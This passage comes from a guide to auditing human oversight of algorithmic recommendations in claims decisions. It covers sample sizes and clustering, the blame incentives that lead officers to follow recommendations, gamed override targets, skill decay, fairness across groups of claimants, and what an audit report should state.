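| 370 | 5 | 8.3 | 45 | 7.3 points |
| 370 | 37 | 1.9 | 195 | 3.5 points |

With only five reviewers, 370 errors give a less precise estimate than 50 errors spread across 50 people. The table assumes equal caseloads, and the estimate is even less precise if one reviewer handles half the cases. The usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval is also too small for five reviewers. It should be about 2.8, which gives a margin of 26 points in the second row.

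This correction matters when the auditor wants to generalise to other staff or to future recruits. If the auditor only wants to know how well these five people did last year, the differences between them are part of the result and don't add uncertainty. The report should state whether the interval is meant to apply only to these five people or to other staff as well.

A trial that withholds the AI's recommendation on some claims also needs a large sample. If officers agree with the system on 80% of claims without seeing its recommendation and 85% when they see it, the trial needs about 900 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if a few officers decide most of the claims.

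### When overriding costs time or invites blame

Officers may follow a recommendation that they believe is wrong because overriding it is risky for them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an additional loss when a mistake goes against the recommendation. Suppose a system recommends stopping a claim. In their model, the officer will pay it only if the chance of fraud is no higher than:

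cost of stopping an honest claim / (cost of stopping an honest claim + cost of paying a fraudulent one + extra blame)

If both mistakes carry a loss of 1 and there is no extra blame, the limit is 50%. If a manager will blame the officer for paying a fraudulent claim that the system had flagged, and this blame adds a loss of 3 for the officer, the limit falls to 20%. An officer who puts the chance of fraud at 30% after reading the file and the recommendation will then stop the claim, although paying it would be better for the agency and the claimant.

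The log records this as agreement, and a trial would correctly attribute the decision to the recommendation. But the officer did not change their mind about the claim, so more training in judging the AI's reliability would not help. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this pressure to follow the recommendation can make having one worse than having none, because it keeps people from acting on what they know. They suggest sometimes withholding the recommendation when the system's prediction is uncertain, so that the officer can decide without that pressure.

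The effect can also work in the other direction, by making a lenient decision safer for the person who makes it. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when the algorithm recommended leniency, though they may have had other reasons too.

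Very short decision times also lead people to follow the system closely, according to *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review published by the French data protection authority's research laboratory. An officer who can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to override it has a similar incentive to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and ensuring that overrides do not harm anyone's career.

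An agency can test whether the effort of overriding affects how often officers do it by randomly giving half of them a screen that asks for a reason whether they accept or override the recommendation. If officers with the new screen override 4% of recommendations and the others override 2%, the old screen probably discouraged overrides. The auditor would still have to score the additional overrides to learn whether they improved the decisions.

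### Targets that staff can meet without checking

A manager worried about rubber-stamping might require officers to override at least 4% of recommendations. Suppose an officer has handled 1,000 claims by the last day of the month and overridden 15. The officer can meet the target by overriding another 25 at random. About one of these overrides will correct an error and the other 24 will introduce one, but the log will look as though oversight has improved.

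Override frequency is reasonable to monitor, as the EDPS checklist suggests, but requiring staff to reach a minimum number of overrides causes problems. An auditor who suspects that staff are overriding recommendations just to reach the minimum can check whether overrides increase at the end of the month or concentrate on small claims, where a mistake is unlikely to attract attention. A maximum override rate creates the opposite problem, because an officer who has reached it must accept any further recommendations, even wrong ones.

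A target for catching planted errors is harder to meet without checking the recommendations, but staff can still game it. They may learn to recognise the test cases or warn each other about them. They can also override every doubtful recommendation, which catches more planted errors but also rejects more correct recommendations. The airport study could not detect this habit because its data did not include false alarms. An agency should therefore report both the catch rate and the share of correct recommendations that staff override, and replace test cases before staff come to recognise them.

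*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it. It recommends monitoring the quality of overrides and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. A log may show an override that had no effect, for instance because a supervisor reversed it or the payment system had already acted. The auditor should therefore trace a sample of overrides through to the payment.

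### When unaided skills fade

Staff who have used a system for years may become worse at working without it, so withholding the AI may not show how accurate they were before it was introduced. Suppose officers were right on 80% of claims before the agency introduced the system. Two years later, they are right on 84% with it and 74% without it.

| Comparison | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|
| With the AI now, against without it now | 10 points |
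| With the AI now, against before its introduction | 4 points |

The ten-point gain estimates how much accuracy the agency would lose if the system failed tomorrow. It overstates the benefit of having introduced the system, because six of the ten points only replace skill that the officers have lost. The four-point gain is closer to that benefit, provided that the claims have not become easier or harder. An agency can calculate the four-point gain only if it measured its officers' accuracy before introducing the system.

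Unaided judgments can change without any loss of skill. In their small disease study, von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated exposure to the AI could change the judgments participants made before seeing its advice on a case. Measuring the AI's influence by withholding it then gives too low an estimate, because people still apply what they have learned from it.

The best protection is to test staff before introducing the system and keep testing them afterwards on cases of similar difficulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduling practice without the machine and regularly measuring how many planted faults people catch on their own. New recruits who have not yet used the system could serve as another comparison, but they also lack job experience.

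### Differences between groups of applicants

An overall catch rate can hide poor protection for some claimants. Suppose 400 of the system's 500 errors affect claimants born in the country and 100 affect claimants born abroad. Officers catch 270 of the 400 and 30 of the 100. The overall catch rate is 60%, but it is 67.5% for claimants born in the country and 30% for those born abroad.

A sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about ten errors affecting claimants born abroad, and the standard error of the rate at which these errors were caught would be more than 14 percentage points. An auditor who found no significant difference between the groups would therefore have little evidence that their catch rates were similar. Investigating more claims from the smaller group, or planting the same number of errors in each group's claims, would allow a better comparison.

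Equal override rates do not show that two groups are treated equally either. Officers might override 4% of recommendations in both groups, but mostly to pay claims in one group and mostly to stop them in the other. The auditor should report how many overrides went in each direction for each group.

In Sweden, Rambjer found that the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers partly offset this by assigning more natives to programmes, but their overrides reduced employment among natives and left it unchanged among immigrants.

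In the child protection trial, teams without the tool investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers allowed for differences in risk. Teams with the tool investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, so that their rate was about the same as for other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills found no clear increase in harm but urge caution because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

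### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge an audit of a live system only if the report gives enough detail to recalculate its main figures. It should state:

- the period, the version of the system, the number of cases and reviewers, and the share of cases handled by the busiest reviewers
- whether the log contains every recommendation, including those that changed after staff edited the data, and how the auditor identified the final decision
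- the override rate for each type of recommendation, reviewer and group of applicants, with the direction of the overrides
- how the auditor established the right answers, and whether the people who did so had seen the recommendation
- how many overrides and agreements the auditor scored, how the auditor chose them, and how many were right
- how many errors the agency planted, how they compare with real errors, and what staff knew about the tests
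- which cases the agency excluded from any comparison without the AI, and whether staff could use another AI system
- what an override costs the reviewer in time, approvals or blame, and any targets in force
- the formula behind each rate, with an interval that allows for clustering by reviewer

The conclusions should go no further than the evidence behind them.

| Evidence | What an auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
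|---|---|---|
| Log alone | How often final decisions differ from recommendations | Whether reviewers check, and what they would decide unaided |
| Log and the AI's error rate | The highest catch rate that the override rate allows | The actual catch rate |
| Scored overrides | Whether overrides are right more often than random ones | How many errors reviewers accept |
| Scored overrides and a sample of agreements | The catch rate, and whether reviewers improve on the AI alone | The recommendation's influence on reviewers |
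| Planted errors | The catch rate for errors of the planted kind | The catch rate for real errors, unless the auditor compares the two |
| Cases assigned to reviewers at random | Whose overrides lead to better or worse outcomes | What reviewers would decide without the system |
| Recommendation withheld at random | The average influence on decisions, and the accuracy gain if the right answers are available | Which individual decisions changed, and how staff would perform if they had never used the system |
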